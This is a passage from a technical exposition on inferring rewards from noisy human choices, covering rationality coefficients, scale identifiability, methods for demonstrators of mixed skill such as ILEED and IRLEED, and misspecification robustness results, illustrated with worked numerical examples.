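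If a group of demonstrators shares a reward, unlimited data determine the ratios between their β coefficients but not the overall scale, so a single anchor is enough for the whole group. If the observer learns that the first person's β is 0.34 per euro, the known ratio implies that the second person's is about 0.10.

### What depends on the shared reward

If the second person is just as careful but cares less about the difference between A and B, the data look the same as if they were less careful. Three options allow a partial test. If one person has log-odds of 1 for A against B and 1 for B against C, a second person with the same reward and half the coefficient would have log-odds of 0.5 and 0.5. If the second person's log-odds were 0.5 and 1 instead, no single ratio would fit, so either the two people want different things or the exponential rule is wrong. People who pass the test could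 still differ in how strongly they feel about everything.

In sequential decisions, the ratio of two people's log-odds doesn't always equal the ratio of their β values. In the earlier two-step example, a maximum-causal-entropy person with β = 1 has log-odds of 1.127 in the first choice and 2 in the final choice. A person with the same reward and β = 2 has log-odds of 2.018 and 4. The final choice gives the correct ratio of 2, but the first gives 1.79, because the person with β = 2 gets less value from the randomness of their own later choices. An observer therefore has to fit the whole policy.

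Ratios are also hard to estimate from few choices. With 100 choices from each person, the standard error of the log-odds is 0.25 for the 80/20 person and 0.20 for the 60/40 person. A 95% interval for the 60/40 person's log-odds runs from roughly 0 to 0.8, so the ratio could be less than 2 or very large.

### Comparing two groups

Econometricians face the same problem when they compare surveys. The commuters from earlier had fitted weights of −0.05 for a minute and −0.20 for a euro. Suppose another city's commuters have −0.10 and −0.40. The second city's weights are exactly double the first's, so comparing them one by one can misleadingly suggest that the two cities want different things.

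Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a test for this in 1993, in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models*. It works roughly as follows:

1. Fit a separate model to each data set.
2. Fit one model to both data sets, with the same weights but an extra number that multiplies all the weights in the second.
3. Check whether the joint model fits significantly worse. With K weights it has K + 1 free numbers instead of 2K, so with a single weight there is nothing to test.
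4. If the joint model holds up, check whether the extra number differs from 1.

The two cities above pass the test with a scale ratio of 2. If the second city's weights were −0.10 and −0.25 instead, their ratios to the first city's weights would be 2 and 1.25, and the joint model would fail with enough data. A minute would be worth 25 cents in the first city and 40 cents in the second, and a difference in noise can't explain that gap.

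Davis, Burton and Kragt describe a heteroscedastic logit, in which groups have the same preferences but their error variance depends on measured features of the person or the task.

### When everyone differs in both ways

A mixed logit model represents variation within a population by giving each person their own weights and estimating how those weights are distributed. Some researchers have argued that most of this variation is a difference in noise. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (2010) describes their view that all of a consumer's weights scale up or down together, so some consumers choose more randomly than others. It fits models with varying noise, varying tastes, or both to ten data sets. *Does scale heterogeneity across individuals matter?* makes a similar comparison.

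Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, argue that these models can't separate differences in noise scale between people from differences in their weights. If the noise scale varies between people, all the fitted weights vary together, so a mixed logit with correlated weights already includes varying noise. Adding a separate term for noise scale changes only the shape of the distribution the model can fit.

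They demonstrate this with a Danish survey in which 2,197 people made 17,020 choices between two routes that differed in time and cost. In the last four models below, the logarithm of each weight follows a normal distribution across people. A higher log-likelihood (closer to zero) means a better fit.

| Model | Free parameters | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights and same noise for everyone | 2 | −11,378.7 |
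| Same weights, noise varies | 3 | −10,257.3 |
| Weights vary independently | 4 | −9,462.8 |
| Weights vary independently, noise varies | 5 | −9,326.5 |
| Weights vary and are correlated | 5 | −9,326.7 |
| Weights vary and are correlated, noise varies | 6 | −9,323.9 |

Letting the noise vary improves the third model by 136 points, but this is not strong evidence that some people are noisier than others, because the fifth model fits equally well with no noise term. Hess and Rose explain that the last three models are formally equivalent, apart from simulation error.

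The log of a weight is the log of the taste plus the log of the scale, so variation in noise adds the same amount to the variance of the log time weight, the variance of the log cost weight and their covariance. The fourth model estimates these at 3.61, 5.61 and 3.44, and attributes the whole covariance to noise. The fifth estimates them at 3.56, 5.39 and 3.28, and attributes everything to taste. The noise variance could be anything from 0 to about 3.60 without changing the fourth model's predictions, so noise could account for anywhere from none to nearly all of the variation in the log time weight.

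Wrongly assuming that people differ only in noise can distort a model's estimates. The second model makes this assumption, and its estimate of the value of an hour of travel is 8.65 kroner, against 37.91 kroner in the first model. An analyst who compared only these two models would choose the second, because it scores more than 1,100 points better.

Hess and Rose allow that analysts can make progress by linking noise to something measurable, by adding other data such as a measure of how engaged survey respondents were, or by using a utility that isn't linear in the weights. They warn that even then the estimated noise may reflect something other than noise.

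The observer learns a person's vector of scaled weights from many of that person's choices. The vector's direction shows how the person trades minutes against euros, so people whose vectors point in different directions have different tastes. Its length combines how much the person cares with how carefully they choose, and the observer can separate the two only by making an assumption.

### Early methods for mixed demonstrators

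Researchers in imitation learning usually have demonstrations from people of different skill and no record of who is good. *VILD* (Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues, 2019) estimates a shared reward and each demonstrator's noise together, without labels from experts. It assumes that each demonstrator first intends an action that suits the shared reward, and that a noisy process specific to that person then turns the intended action into the one they carry out. The likelihood averages over the intended actions that could have led to the observed one. Tangkaratt and colleagues report that their method outperformed existing ones on simulated continuous-control tasks.

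Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, learn a policy directly, without estimating a reward. Their method, ILEED, assigns each demonstrator an expertise ρ between 0 and 1, which can vary by state, since someone may be good at washing dishes and bad at vacuuming. With finitely many actions, the demonstrator follows the best policy with weight ρ and picks uniformly at random with weight 1 − ρ.

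In this model, the two people who pick A 80% and 60% of the time deviate from an even split by 0.3 and 0.1, so one has three times the expertise of the other. Under the exponential rule, the ratio was 3.4. The two ratios measure different things, so a ratio of "rationality" means little unless the noise model is specified.

The overall level of expertise is also ambiguous here. The best policy might pick A 80% of the time, with the demonstrators' expertise at 1 and 1/3, or it might always pick A, with their expertise at 0.6 and 0.2. Beliaev and colleagues show that the best policy becomes unique if the observer already knows which skills each state requires and the states' skills overlap in the right way. Lowering everyone's expertise in one state then also changes it in other states, where the observed choices may be inconsistent with the change. They tested ILEED on small grid worlds, robot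 control and chess endgames, and it beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average and up to 60%.

### IRLEED: precision and reward error

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025) introduce IRLEED, a method for inferring rewards from people who may be wrong about the reward as well as noisy. The true reward is θ · f, where f lists the features of a situation and θ their weights. Person i acts on the weights θ + ε_i, where ε_i is a personal error, and follows the maximum-causal-entropy model with coefficient β_i, which Beliaev and Pedarsani call precision.

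Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning treats all demonstrations as coming from one person. It looks for a policy that matches the demonstrations' average features. Since the reward is a weighted sum of features, this policy earns the demonstrators' average reward, and that average includes the bad demonstrators.

IRLEED chooses θ, ε_i and β_i to maximise the likelihood. By the scale argument from earlier, person i's behaviour depends only on the scaled weights

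u_i = β_i(θ + ε_i).

Take the simple case where every action has one possible outcome and there is no discounting. The log-probability of a route is then u_i · f(route) − log Z(u_i), where f(route) adds up the features along the route and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The derivative of log Z is the average of f that the model predicts. So, per route, the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to u_i is

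g_i = (average features in person i's demonstrations) − (average features the model predicts).

The same formula holds in the general maximum-causal-entropy model. The chain rule then gives the three gradients:

- for the shared weights, Σ β_i g_i, summed over the people;
- for a person's error, β_i g_i;
- for a person's coefficient, (θ + ε_i) · g_i.

These assume that everyone gives the same number of demonstrations. Otherwise each g_i also has to be multiplied by that number.

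The gradient for θ multiplies each person's difference from the model's prediction by β_i, so people with a high β_i count more. Suppose a careful person with β = 2 averages 0.1 more dock visits per trip than the model predicts, and a careless one with β = 0.5 averages 0.3 fewer. The weighted sum is 2 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.05, which raises the dock's reward weight, whereas an unweighted sum would lower it. The careful person should count more because their departure from the prediction is less likely to be an accident.

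The gradient for β_i is the reward that person i collected minus the reward the model predicts, both measured with the person's own mistaken weights. If the person collects less reward than predicted, the estimate of β_i falls. Setting the gradient to zero gives the same condition as estimating β from a known reward, except that the reward is now an estimate too.

### Why the solution is not unique

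Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true θ maximises the likelihood, but they say it is not the only maximiser and do not guarantee finding it. They also warn that the method could set the shared reward to zero and explain every demonstrator's behaviour through personal errors.

The problem goes further than that. The likelihood depends only on the vectors u_i. Given the best-fitting u_i, choose any shared weights θ and any positive β_i, and set

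ε_i = u_i/β_i − θ.

The fit is unchanged, so every θ is a maximiser, including the negative of the true one. With 5 people and 10 features, the data determine 50 numbers, but the model has 65 parameters.

Suppose two people have scaled weights of (3, 1) and (1, 1). The true weights could be (3, 1), with the second person undervaluing the first feature, or (1, 1), with the first person overvaluing it, and more demonstrations would not settle which.

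This also limits the effect of weighting by β_i. At the maximum every g_i is zero, so any weighted sum of them is zero too. The weights affect the search's path, and so which of the equally good answers it reaches, but they don't make one answer more likely than another.

For more complex tasks, Beliaev and Pedarsani replace θ and ε_i with neural networks and penalise the size of the errors, assuming that people's rewards differ only slightly from a common one. The penalty makes the choice of θ less arbitrary by favouring a shared reward close to everyone's. It can't remove an error that everyone shares, because the shared reward would absorb it. It also doesn't fix the scale, because dividing θ and all the errors by 100 and multiplying every β_i by 100 leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes a squared penalty 10,000 times smaller. On its own, the penalty therefore favours tiny rewards and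 huge coefficients. In practice, the scale must depend on the starting values, the learning rates and when training stops.

If all the ε_i are zero, the demonstrators share a reward and differ only in β_i. The ratios of the coefficients are then identifiable, and the weighting by β_i affects the best θ because usually no single θ fits everyone perfectly.

### Results for IRLEED

In the gridworld experiment, Beliaev and Pedarsani generated five demonstrators from their own model and collected 40 trajectories from each. They varied the typical size of β_i and of the reward errors across 121 settings and ran each setting 100 times. On average, the IRLEED policy earned 30.3% more reward than the policy from maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The advantage grew with the reward errors, especially when β was high, so the gain seems to come more from modelling mistaken rewards than from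 modelling noise.

They also ran tests on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, with three artificial demonstrators. The table gives each learned policy's reward relative to the best demonstrator's when the methods could learn only from recorded data. The IQ-Learn method treats all demonstrations as the work of a single expert.

| Precision | Accuracy of reward | ILEED | IQ-Learn | IRLEED |
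|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 0.84 | 0.81 | 1.34 |
| Low | High | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.18 |
| High | Low | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.14 |
| High | High | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

IRLEED beat the best demonstrator whenever the data were flawed, and did no better than the other methods when the data were clean. Its 1.34 in the first row looks slightly better than it is because it is relative to the best demonstrator, who scored only 171 there, compared with 277 in the last row. The 1.34 corresponds to a score of about 229, which is below what all three methods achieved with clean data.

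For two Atari games, Beliaev and Pedarsani combined recordings of a trained computer player with recordings of skilled people:

| Game and data | ILEED | IQ-Learn | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders, computer player only | 783 | 754 | 768 |
| Space Invaders, both | 802 | 755 | 910 |
| Qbert, computer player only | 5,926 | 8,092 | 8,049 |
| Qbert, both | 5,511 | 8,182 | 9,336 |

With the combined data, IRLEED scored 17% higher than IQ-Learn and 41% higher than ILEED on average, over five runs. But the people in these recordings were better players than the computer, averaging 1,801 against 1,285 in Space Invaders. Their recordings were hard to use because they were web browser screenshots with different colours and timing. Any low "expertise" the method assigned them would reflect the recording, so β_i can't be read as a person's rationality here.

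None of these experiments compares the estimated β_i with the true values, and Beliaev and Pedarsani examined the recovered rewards only in the gridworld. The results are good evidence that the method learns better policies from mixed data, but they provide little evidence of whether it measures rationality correctly.

### One person before and after a prompt

A person can also be more careful about one part of a task than another. Someone guiding a robot arm that carries coffee across a table may focus on keeping the cup upright and forget about the laptop nearby. *Robots That Know What to Ask*, the 2026 paper that gives each feature its own coefficient, treats this person as two demonstrators with the same reward, one before the robot draws attention to the neglected feature and one after.

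The robot first measures how much each feature varies across the initial demonstrations. A feature should vary little if the person is trying to control it. The robot compares this variation with the variation in simulated demonstrations where the demonstrator did or did not care about the feature, and also uses a language model's estimate of which features matter in the task. It then tells the person which feature it is uncertain about and asks for more demonstrations.

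For each feature j, the first set of demonstrations reveals β_jθ_j and the second reveals β′_jθ_j. Their ratio shows how much the person's attention to that feature changed, but not whether the laptop matters more than the upright cup. To determine that, the method assumes a high coefficient for attended features and a low one for neglected features, and swaps them after the prompt.

Twelve people tested the approach on a real robot arm. Each person gave demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot's current behaviour, and after the robot named the feature it was unsure about. On a scale where 1 is the full range of possible outcomes, the quality of the learned reward rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. It fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after people watched the robot.

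Most of that advantage seems to come from the assumed coefficients. Without them, the demonstrations from people who had heard the feature's name made the reward worse by 0.017. When the experimenters used the assumed coefficients in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer statistically significant. But people who heard the feature's name became less consistent about the other features, which fits the low coefficients. So the assumption has some support, although twelve people are too few to establish how large the two coefficients should be.

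### Fixing the coefficients in advance

An observer who has a rough idea of how good each demonstrator is might set the coefficients beforehand and estimate only the reward. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, prove that this can fail badly, even when one demonstrator is almost perfect.

Their counterexample has one choice between a good option and a bad one. One demonstrator picks the good option nearly always, and m others always pick the bad one. The observer gives the first a coefficient β_g and each of the others a coefficient β_b, and estimates the reward gap Δ between the good and bad options, which lies between −1 and 1. At Δ = 0, each person pulls the estimate by

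β × (share of good choices − ½).

Suppose β_g = 4, β_b = 0.5 and the near-perfect demonstrator is right 95% of the time. The near-perfect demonstrator pulls the estimated gap upwards by 4 × 0.45 = 1.8, and each bad demonstrator pulls it downwards by 0.25. Eight bad demonstrators are enough to make the estimate negative, and 17 bring it to about −0.67. Kim and colleagues show that for any fixed positive coefficients, enough bad demonstrators can push the estimate arbitrarily close to −1.

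The model goes wrong because no β ≥ 0 can describe someone who always picks the worse of two options. Even β = 0 predicts the better option half the time. As the number of such demonstrators grows, the fitted model becomes more likely to rank the worse option higher.

Kim and colleagues cite IRLEED in connection with this baseline, but IRLEED estimates its coefficients. If everyone shares one reward, estimating them doesn't help in this example. Suppose there is one near-perfect demonstrator and one bad one. If the good option is better, the best fit gives the bad demonstrator β = 0, and the two demonstrators' log-likelihoods per choice add up to −0.20 − 0.69 = −0.89. If the bad option is better, the near-perfect demonstrator gets β = 0 and the bad one gets a very large β, for a total of −0.69. The second explanation fits better because the bad demonstrator is perfectly consistent while the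 good one occasionally slips, and a model with a shared reward infers rationality from consistency, even when the consistent choices are wrong.

Kim and colleagues use prior knowledge about skill differently. The observer sets a limit on how much reward each demonstrator could be losing, then keeps only the rewards that respect all these limits. In the example, a limit of 0.05 for the near-perfect person rules out any gap below about −0.05. The bad demonstrators get a limit of 1, which rules out nothing, so their number doesn't matter. The approach needs the rewards to be normalised (they add up to 1), and the limits have to match that scale. If the observer doesn't know the limits, Kim and colleagues suggest tuning them, which gives up much of the guarantee.

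They compared the two approaches in a grid of 400 squares with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They scored each inferred reward by how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best policy under that reward, so lower is better. With one demonstrator, the maximum-entropy estimate scored 0.564 and the new method 0.389. With 20 demonstrators, the scores were 0.550 and 0.043. The maximum-entropy method used β = 1 for every demonstrator, so the experiment doesn't test different coefficients. It does show why one coefficient per person can be too crude, since each demonstrator's expertise was limited to one portal. ILEED addresses the same problem by letting expertise vary by state.

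### Choosing among teachers

When the observer can choose which teacher to ask, a noisier teacher can be more useful than the most rational one. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) considers teachers who compare two items, share one reward and have different rationality coefficients that the observer knows.

As with demonstrations, perfect choices reveal only an order, and mistakes show how close two options are. The information that one answer carries about the gap d between A and B is

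β²p(1 − p),

where p is the probability of picking the better option. If d = 1, this is 0.197 for a teacher with β = 1, 0.439 for β = 2.4 and 0.0045 for β = 10. Once the observer knows roughly how big the gap is, one answer from the teacher with β = 1 is worth about 43 answers from the teacher with β = 10. The best β is about 2.4/d, so smaller gaps call for more careful teachers.

At the start, however, the observer doesn't know which option is better. Barnett and colleagues found that a high β is more informative when the observer's belief about the reward gap is spread evenly around zero, because a careful teacher's choices quickly reveal the gap's sign. When the belief is narrow and mostly on one side of zero, a lower β is more informative.

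Their algorithm draws a pair of items at random and computes, for each teacher, how accurate the algorithm's belief would be on average after that teacher's answer. It then asks the teacher whose answer would give the highest expected accuracy. They prove that the belief converges to the true reward if all the coefficients are positive and finite. On average, each answer favours the true reward over any reward that predicts different answers, and this evidence grows without limit over many random questions.

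The algorithm was tested on simulated restaurant choices, with ratings that depended on cleanliness, spiciness and whether the restaurant was vegan-friendly. In each of 100 runs, the observer asked 100 questions, and the algorithm chose which of 21 teachers, with β from 0 to 4, would answer each one. It did better than always asking the most rational teacher, picking a teacher at random or always using β = 1. It tended to ask more rational teachers first and noisier ones later.

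With a single teacher, a wrong β only rescales every reward gap by the same factor, but with several teachers it can also distort the relative sizes of the gaps. Suppose one teacher picks A over B 80% of the time and another picks B over C 80% of the time. An observer who thinks both have the same β will conclude that the two gaps are equal. But if the first teacher's β is 3.4 times the second's, the gap between B and C is 3.4 times as large as the gap between A and B. Asking both teachers about the same pair would reveal the ratio of their βs, provided they have the same reward function.

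## When a wrong rationality level does no harm

Suppose a person's rationality coefficient is 4, but an observer assumes it is 1. With unlimited data, the inferred reward comes out four times too large. This does no harm if a machine only has to find the best policy, because multiplying every reward by four doesn't change which policy is best. Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this in their 2023 paper on misspecification: an observer can assume any positive rationality coefficient and still rank every policy correctly. But the proof relies on assumptions that often don't hold for real observers, and some uses of a reward need more than a correct ranking.

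### What counts as robust

Skalse and Abate write f for the rule the observer assumes the person uses to turn rewards into policies, and g for the rule the person actually uses. The person has a true reward r* and follows the policy g(r*). The observer sees this policy and looks for a reward r̂ such that f(r̂) = g(r*). The observer's model is misspecified if f and g differ.

The paper uses two standards for judging r̂. The looser standard requires r̂ and r* to have the same optimal policies. The stricter standard requires them to rank all policies in the same order, including policies that choose at random. The rule f is robust to misspecification with g if

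1. r₁ and r₂ are equivalent by the chosen standard whenever f(r₁) = g(r₂);
2. f can produce every policy that g can produce;
3. r₁ and r₂ are equivalent by the chosen standard whenever f(r₁) = f(r₂);
4. f and g differ.

Condition 1 is the main requirement, since it guarantees that any reward the observer might infer is good enough. Condition 2 guarantees that the observer can always find some reward that fits. Condition 3 requires the observer's method to work when the model is correct, which rules out cases where the method succeeds only because g never produces the behaviour for which inference under f would fail. Condition 4 requires f and g to differ, since otherwise the model isn't misspecified.

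### The theorem and why it holds

By the stricter standard, the Boltzmann-rational model with any positive coefficient is robust to misspecification with g if and only if g is also Boltzmann-rational with a different positive coefficient. The same holds for the maximum-causal-entropy model and its coefficient. In both cases, g's coefficient can depend on the reward function. For example, someone might choose twice as carefully if the dock were worth twice as much. This does no harm because the observer only sees the person act on one reward function.

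To see why, let β* be the person's true coefficient and β̂ the observer's assumed one. The observer needs a reward that produces the person's policy when the coefficient is β̂. The reward

r̂ = (β*/β̂) r*

does this, because β̂r̂ = β*r* and behaviour depends only on the scaled reward. Every other reward that fits differs from this one only by potential shaping or by moving reward between the places where an action might lead without changing the average. These changes add the same amount to the expected total of every policy that starts from the same place, so

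total under r̂ = (β*/β̂) × total under r* + a constant.

The factor β*/β̂ is positive, so the ranking is unchanged.

The theorem also implies that if an observer misreads someone's behaviour and still ranks all policies correctly, the only error in the observer's model was β. A policy's expected total reward is a weighted sum of the rewards, where the weights measure how often the policy makes each move. Two such sums can rank all policies identically only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Skalse and Abate use this to prove that two rewards give the same ranking exactly when they differ by shaping, by moving reward between landing places, or by positive scaling. Shaping and moving reward don't affect behaviour, and scaling the reward affects it exactly as changing β does.

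By the looser standard, the Boltzmann-rational model is robust to any noise that leaves every action possible and the best action most likely in every state. A model that assumes perfect choice is robust to no misspecification by either standard, because a perfect chooser who takes every optimal action reveals exactly which actions are optimal. The model would therefore infer different optimal actions from any other pattern of choices.

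### Errors in the discount factor and the dynamics

The observer also has to assume a discount factor γ and the dynamics, meaning the probabilities of where each action leads. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in either assumption, however small, fails both standards if the person's actions can affect where they end up.

In the two-step example, suppose a Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 has a discount factor of 0.9. Going right leads to a prize of 2 one step later, so R is worth 1.8, while L is worth 1. The observer knows β but assumes that γ is 0.91. A reward of −0.02 for R, with the other rewards unchanged, would explain the behaviour and is almost correct. But a reward of −91.02 for R, followed by 102 and 100 in s1, fits just as well, because −91.02 + 0.91 × 102 is also 1.8. If a machine then plans with this second reward function and the correct discount factor of 0.9, R is worth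 only 0.78, and the machine goes left.

An error in the assumed dynamics can cause the same problem. Suppose a slippery move reaches the dock 90% of the time and the rug 10% of the time, but the observer assumes 89% and 11%. Rewards of −10 for the dock and 90 for the rug average 1 under the observer's figures, just as a reward of 1 for both places would. Under the true figures, the rewards of −10 and 90 average 0.

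In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure how large these errors can get. They use a distance between reward functions that is 0 if the two rank all policies identically, about 0.5 if they are unrelated, and 1 if they rank policies in opposite orders. Any error in β gives a distance of 0, while an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or the dynamics can give a distance of about 0.5 or more. The distance ignores scale because its calculation divides each reward by its length, so the 0 for β shows only that the inferred reward ranks policies correctly.

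The results for the discount factor and the dynamics describe the worst case. An observer who infers a Boltzmann-rational person's reward with γ = 0.91 and also plans with 0.91, in the same environment, still finds the best policy. This is because the inferred reward reproduces the person's choice probabilities, and the person's most likely action in each state is the best one. The damage in the example required both a switch to another discount factor and rewards of around 100, so limiting the size of the rewards would have limited the damage.

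Limiting the size of the rewards makes an error in β more harmful. The theorem assumes that rewards can be any size, that the data are unlimited, that one coefficient covers all the choices, and that the noise has the form specified in the model. Its only measure of the result is the ranking of policies.

### Limits on the size of the reward

Suppose three options have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and a person with β* = 4 chooses among them. They pick the best option 87% of the time, the middle one 12% and the worst one 2%. The observer assumes β̂ = 1. Rewards of 4, 2 and 0 would fit these choices perfectly, but the observer's method only allows rewards between 0 and 1.

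The best-fitting rewards are then 1, 0 and 0. The best option's reward is at its upper limit, and the model predicts that the person picks that option 58% of the time and each of the others 21%. The middle option's predicted share is already higher than its true share of 12%, so raising its reward would worsen the fit. The observer concludes that the middle option is no better than the worst.

A machine using these rewards would take a 40% chance of the best option (with the worst one otherwise) over the middle option for certain, even though the gamble is really worth 0.4 and the middle option 0.5. It would even take a 1% chance of the best option, which is worth 0.49 less than the middle option on average. The table shows the best fit for other assumed coefficients. Its last column gives the chance of the best option at which the gamble and the middle option are equally good under the fitted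 rewards. The correct figure is 50%.

| Assumed β̂ | Inferred rewards | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5, 0.25, 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 1, 0.34, 0 | 34% |
| 2 | 1, 0.05, 0 | 5% |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0% |

Even a coefficient of 3 is low enough for the machine to take the 40% gamble. A coefficient that is too high does no harm here, because scaling down the true rewards compensates for it, and the smaller rewards still fit between 0 and 1. With finite data, though, too high a coefficient makes the observer overconfident.

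Other constraints can make a high coefficient harmful, as they did for the robot that assumed too low a temperature for its user while forcing the weights to sum to 1.

In the longer paper that followed, Skalse and Abate state that their positive results carry over to any restricted set of rewards, but the three-option example is a counterexample. They assume in the proof that if f can produce every policy that g can, this remains true when both are limited to the same smaller set of rewards. But with β̂ = 1 and rewards between 0 and 1, the model can make the best option at most 2.7 times as likely as the worst, while the person picks it 55 times as often as the worst. In their paper on sensitivity, Skalse and Abate correctly require the rescaled reward to be in the allowed set.

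### Limited data

The theorem assumes that the observer knows the person's exact policy. Real observers estimate it from a finite number of choices, and Skalse and Abate prove that for any continuous model, an arbitrarily small error in the estimate can reverse the inferred ranking of policies. This happens because a tiny reward and its negative produce almost the same behaviour but rank policies in opposite orders. Requiring rewards to have a minimum length doesn't help, because shaping can lengthen a tiny reward without changing how it ranks policies.

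This matters most for careless people facing large stakes. A person with β = 0.01 picks an option worth 1 more than the alternative 50.25% of the time. An observer would need about 150,000 choices to be reasonably sure which option the person prefers, whatever coefficient the observer assumes.

A wrong coefficient causes another problem if the observer has a prior on the rewards. Suppose A is worth 1 more than B to a person, C is worth 1 more than D, and the person's coefficient β is 1.39, so they pick the better option of each pair 80% of the time. The observer has seen 1,000 choices between A and B but only 10 between C and D, and the person picked the better option in exactly 80% of the choices for each pair. The prior on each reward difference is normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

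With the correct β, the most probable differences are 1.00 for A and B and 0.77 for C and D. With β̂ = 0.2, both should grow about sevenfold, but they become 6.04 and 0.55. The 1,000 choices between A and B outweigh the prior, but the 10 between C and D do not. The observer now thinks getting B instead of A is eleven times as bad as getting D instead of C, when the two losses are equally bad.

More data would fix this if it covered both pairs. Unlike the limit on reward size, a normal prior allows every reward, so its influence fades as the data grows.

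### One coefficient for every choice

The theorem lets the person's coefficient depend on their reward function, but not on the state they are in. Suppose that in the undiscounted two-step example, a Boltzmann-rational person is hasty at the first choice, with β = 0.2, and careful at the second, with β = 4. The log-odds of choosing R over L are 0.2, and those of choosing the better action in s1 are 8. An observer who assumes β̂ = 1 at both choices concludes that going right and then choosing well earns only 0.2 more reward than L, while a mistake in s1 loses 8.

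| Policy | True total | Inferred total, with L set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 1 |
| R, then the better action | 2 | 1.2 |
| R, then the worse action | 0 | −6.8 |

The inferred reward still gives the correct optimal policy, as the looser standard guarantees, because the person picks the best action most often in both states. But suppose the robot that uses this reward has a faulty gripper and performs the wrong action in s1 10% of the time. Going right is worth 1.8 under the person's true reward, so the robot should still do it. It is worth only 0.4 under the inferred reward, so the robot goes left.

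An observer who gives several demonstrators the same coefficient when their real ones differ can distort the reward in the same way.

### Noise of a different form

If the noise isn't exponential, no choice of β̂ gives the right ranking in general. Suppose a person picks the best of the three options, worth 1, 0.5 and 0, 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The observer concludes that the middle and worst options are equally good, whatever β̂ is. The observer still identifies the best option correctly, but the machine again takes gambles it should refuse.

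Confusing the two standard models can be worse, because the observer may infer the wrong best policy. If the rewards in the two-step example are changed so that L gives 2.1 and both actions in s1 give 2, L is the best choice. But a maximum-causal-entropy person with β = 1 gives s1 a soft value of 2 + log 2 = 2.69, so they pick R 64% of the time. An observer who assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational concludes that going right earns more than going left. Changing β̂ changes the size of the inferred difference but not its sign. The error disappears only if the person's own β is above about 6.9, because the bonus for having two good options is then smaller than L's advantage of 0.1.

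A person may never take a certain action, and neither model can reproduce this exactly because both give every action a positive probability. Skalse and Abate don't see this as a serious obstacle, because they expect most sensible algorithms to treat the missing action as very unlikely.

### Uses that depend on the scale

Even if all the other premises hold, a correct ranking of policies isn't always enough. Skalse and Abate recommend choosing the standard of equivalence according to how the inferred reward will be used. Ranking policies the same way is the right standard for a machine that only maximises the inferred reward. In other uses, the factor β*/β̂ affects the decision.

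**Adding another objective.** In the first robot example, going round the rug was worth 0.58 more to the person than driving over it. Suppose the longer trip also costs 0.8 in electricity, on the same scale, so the robot should drive over the rug. If the person has β* = 1 and the observer assumes 0.5, the inferred rewards double. Going round then seems to be worth 1.16 more, so the robot spends 0.8 on a benefit of 0.58. A designer could hide the error by raising the weight on electricity until the robot drives over the rug, but that weight would be wrong for a user for whom β̂ was off by a different factor.

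**Comparing with a fixed cost or threshold.** Suppose a program searches for flats on someone's behalf, each viewing costs 0.3, and the program stops when the expected improvement from another viewing falls below that. If the true expected improvement is 0.2, the program should stop, but if β̂ is half of β*, it estimates 0.4 and carries on. Similarly, a machine that asks the person a question whenever the answer seems worth more than the interruption will ask too often if β̂ is too low and too rarely if β̂ is too high.

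**Planning at a different temperature.** Many learning algorithms add an entropy bonus, which makes the machine act somewhat randomly. Suppose a person with β* = 4 chooses between two options whose rewards differ by 1, and the observer assumes β̂ = 40. The observer then infers a difference of 0.1. A machine that plans with a coefficient of 5 would pick the better option 99.3% of the time under the true reward, but only 62% of the time under the inferred one. If the machine plans with β̂ instead, the error cancels, and it picks each option with the same probability as the person, so it also makes the person's mistakes equally often.

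In Skalse and Abate's framework, if the purpose of the reward is to compute a noisy policy at a fixed temperature, two rewards are equivalent only if they produce the same noisy policy. A lemma in their 2023 paper then implies that the observer's model isn't robust to any misspecification, including any error in β.

Assuming the wrong rationality level can do harm when a machine compares rewards between people. Suppose Ann has β = 4 and would lose 1 if a machine ignored her request, while Ben has β = 1 and would lose 2. An observer who assumes β̂ = 1 for both infers losses of 4 and 2. A machine that uses these estimates and can help only one of them would help Ann, although Ben has more to lose. The inferred ranking of each person's own options is still correct, so checking the inferred rewards one person at a time would not reveal the mistake.

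## Measured effects of assuming the wrong rationality level

A wrong rationality coefficient is harmless when the observer has unlimited data and the inferred reward can take any size. But most experiments let the observer see only a few choices and fix the size of the reward. Overestimating the coefficient then usually does more harm than underestimating it.

Suppose an observer knows that a person's rewards for two options are either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and considers both equally likely. The person then picks the first option 6 times out of 10. If the observer assumes a rationality level of β̂, each choice multiplies the odds by exp(β̂) in favour of the reward that ranks the chosen option higher. Four choices on each side cancel, so the odds in favour of (1, 0) are exp(2β̂), which is about 2 to 1 if β̂ = 0.4 and 22,000 to 1 if β̂ = 5.

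A person whose true coefficient is 0.4 picks the better option 60% of the time. When ten of their choices split 6 to 4, the option chosen more often is the better one 69% of the time, so the correct odds are about 2 to 1. An observer who gives odds of 22,000 to 1 is wrong in almost one in three of these cases.

Both observers think the same reward is more likely, but they may act differently. Suppose a machine can also take a safe option worth 0.8 under either reward. With β̂ = 0.4, it estimates that the first option is worth 0.69 and takes the safe one. With β̂ = 5, it takes the first option and gets 0.11 less on average than the safe option would give.

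A high β̂ can also change which reward looks more likely. Suppose a person picks the first of two options 8 times out of 10, and the candidate rewards are (1, 0), which means they prefer the first option, and (0, 0), which means they don't care which one they get.

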